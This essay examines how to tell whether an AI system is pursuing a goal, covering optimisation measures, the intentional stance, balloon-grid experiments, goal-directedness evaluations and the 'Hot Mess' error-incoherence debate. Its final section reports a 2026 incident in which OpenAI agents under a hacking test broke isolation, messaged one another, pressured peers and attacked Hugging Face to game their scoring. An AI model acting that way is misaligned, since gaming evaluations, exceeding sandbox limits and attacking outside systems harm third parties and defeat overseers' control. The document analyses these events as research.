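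Even when we know a system's goal, the number of bits of optimisation we attribute to it depends on what we compare the outcome with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals, includes a default distribution, meaning what we would expect if the system did not act. If we compare where a river ends with a random point on the map, reaching the sea counts as many bits, but if we compare it with where water normally flows on that landscape, it counts as almost none.

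Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which is counted in bits, doesn't distinguish an agent from a thermostat. If an unheated room would be within half a degree of 20°C for only one hour in 32, a thermostat that keeps it there exerts 5 bits of optimisation. The measure also ignores effort, as one of Yudkowsky's readers complained. A burglar who tries 1,024 keys until one opens the door gets the same 10 bits as the owner, who knows which key to use. Bits measure how narrow a target something hits, so we need other evidence to find out how it hit the target.

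### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the design stance, we predict that it will do what its maker built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, something is an agent if we can predict it reliably and well using the intentional stance. List's account of free will uses the same idea.

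*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so we would still need physics. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is much simpler for a Go program, because a mechanical description of AlphaGo's network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words.

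Some people object that this makes agency depend on the observer's limitations. Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance towards people, since it could follow the workings of our brains as we follow the parts of a machine. Dennett replied to this kind of objection that such a mind would miss a real pattern. This is plausible for the drive to the airport, because someone who calculated every movement of the driver's muscles would know that the car would arrive but might never notice that it would also have arrived by a different road.

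### A test with coloured balloons

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. In their computer simulation, a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer compares two kinds of explanation for its path:

- A device reacts to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these, and a rule assigns a move to each.
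- An agent is trying to reach one of the balloons. It usually takes a step on a shortest route, but sometimes makes a mistake.

The calculation averages over many possible devices and many possible agents, treats the two kinds as equally likely at the start, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)].

The results for four of the paths, converted into odds, were:

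| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. This inefficient path was still stronger evidence of agency than the perfect one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a random device would have been very unlikely to end up there. An agent can therefore be recognisable even when it acts inefficiently.

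The random path matters most for whether unpredictability is evidence of agency. Both explanations predicted it slightly worse than assuming that a four-sided die chose every move, which would give the path a probability of 1/4¹⁰⁰. The random moves were mild evidence against agency, because an agent would have made some progress towards a balloon.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Orseau and colleagues found that this path looked more like the work of a device if they considered only agents that stick to one goal, but overwhelmingly like the work of an agent if they allowed agents to change goals occasionally. The result therefore depends on which agents the observer considers. A triangle whose goal was to follow the walls could not have counted as an agent with that goal, because the list of possible goals included only balloons.

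Any practical version of this test has to specify the possible goals. That list is short for a triangle among balloons, but nobody can list everything a language model might be trying to do. If the observer allows very complicated goals, she can fit one to any path, as with the coin. Orseau and colleagues reduce this risk in their general theory by giving complicated goals and complicated devices a lower starting probability. They did not test whether their results match people's judgements.

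### Changing what an action does

Experimenting on a system gives stronger evidence of agency than watching it does. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues define agents as "systems that would adapt their policy" if they knew that their decisions influenced the world differently (quoted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, 2025). A policy is a system's way of choosing actions. To test for agency in this sense, an experimenter changes what an action leads to, lets the system find out, and sees whether it starts choosing differently.

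A thermostat and its owner can both keep a room at 20 degrees, but only the owner uses the heating switch because of what it does. The difference becomes visible if an electrician wires the heating backwards, so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat will switch it on and leave it on all night as the room gets colder. The owner will notice within an hour or so and turn it off.

The definition is less clear about trained systems. If the rules of Go changed, a finished copy of AlphaGo would keep playing as before, but its developers could retrain it to play well under the new ones. So AlphaGo "would adapt" only if we count the training as part of the system. A language model that reads the new rules and changes its play in the same conversation is a clearer case of adapting, because nobody has to retrain it.

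A system may also have a goal without pursuing it very hard. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal. They tested each model on the parts of a task separately, used the results to estimate how well it could do the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

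This method distinguishes a lack of ability from a lack of effort, but it measures only the pursuit of a given goal. A model that did badly because it was pursuing a different goal would get the same low score as one pursuing no goal. The models tested are also more than a year old, and developers have since trained models to work on tasks for much longer.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

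Mistakes can also be evidence about goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a model pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. If it goes wrong differently each time, no single goal explains its failures. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the average error into

error = bias² + variance.

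Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their mistakes that were inconsistent. On easy questions, larger models' mistakes were more consistent than smaller models' mistakes. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share stayed the same or rose with model size, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something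 like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The blogger RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that rarely errs could count as extremely incoherent if its few errors were inconsistent, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as coherent. He also thinks the results on model size are mixed at best, and that nobody can extrapolate from them to AI far more capable than people.

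A small calculation supports his complaint about the measure. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each attempt passed. Take a single test that a model passes in a fraction p of its attempts. The average squared error is 1 − p, the bias squared is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives

p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

A model that never passes a test has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times out of ten has 0.9. On a single test, a model's error-incoherence automatically rises as the model improves. This doesn't apply to a whole set of tests, where a few that the model always fails can keep the figure low. But it shows why a high figure doesn't necessarily mean the model is muddled.

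Replying to RobertM, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

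Question difficulty may explain the inconsistency, since models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in the long attempts, although both were right about as often. The researchers did not investigate the cause, and a model may reason for longer because it is already switching between answers.

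A system can make inconsistent mistakes and still have a goal. A darts player who aims at the bull's-eye misses in every direction, so nearly all of her error is variance. Someone throwing blindfolded also misses in every direction. We can tell that the first player is aiming because her darts land close to the bull's-eye, and would still do so if someone moved the board.

### The attack on Hugging Face

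In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. During the tests, about 700 of its AI agents took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, sent investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared in August. OpenAI's own report drew partly on theirs, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication or check its claims.

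The incident was alarming in large part because nobody expected it. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One of the investigators wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This surprise is evidence about how well people understood the system, but by itself it doesn't distinguish agents with a goal from a complicated machine that had gone wrong.

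The week before, on 4 July, agents used one of OpenAI's internal systems so heavily that it stopped working. As far as we know, OpenAI had not foreseen this either, but there is no sign that any agent was trying to cause it. A faulty program sending requests at random could have caused the same failure. The likelihood ratio for the breakdown is therefore close to 1, even though it was unforeseen and did some damage.

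Other facts are much more likely if the agents were pursuing a goal. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do in the permitted way, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They divided the work, tried several approaches at once and moved on to others when these failed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. An agent that had coordinated much of the effort asked others to look for something specific on Hugging Face's systems. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when they didn't find it, which it would have had no reason to do if it had been attacking without a goal.

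The agents' false belief about the scoring is perhaps the best evidence. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work, see how they had got the answers, and fail them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have had full marks just by submitting what they had. If we knew only how the scoring really worked, we would expect them to submit and stop. They carried on for days, which makes sense only if we take account of what they believed. In cases like this, the intentional stance predicts behaviour that a description of the actual situation would get wrong.

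Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. This looks like devotion to a shared goal, and Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as generally inclined to help their peers. Recruitment and training may also explain it. Other agents often recruited the volunteers, sometimes with considerable pressure, and chose ones with little time left. At least one was told that it had nothing to lose, because the scorer would fail it anyway. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated the messages as instructions.

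The 700 attackers provide fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same research model and they were reading each other's messages. If the attacks were independent, and each was ten times likelier under one explanation than another, the combined ratio would be 10⁷⁰⁰. But once we know how one copy responds to such messages, it's not very surprising that the others respond the same way.

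The evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of the material. They warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They also quote the agents' written reasoning, but a model's account of its own thinking can be false, as it was when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59. The agents' reasoning is more credible here because it matches what they went on to do.

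A reader commenting on the investigator's essay suggests that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. This is a good argument against attributing hatred of Hugging Face or a wish for power to the agents. But something that tries hard to complete a task, and changes its methods when they fail, is an agent in the minimal sense. The agents' goal came from the test, much as the goal of moving fast came from Karl Sims. But his towers would have fallen the same way whatever happened around them, because the search had adapted to the objective, whereas the agents at OpenAI adapted themselves while the test was running.

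The incident doesn't look like the accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect, because so many of the failures were in the same direction. However, they also wrote that if developers train a model on a poorly chosen objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so it isn't clear whether that happened here.

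A direct experiment would have been to tell some agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. Agents that only wanted to pass should then have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access either.
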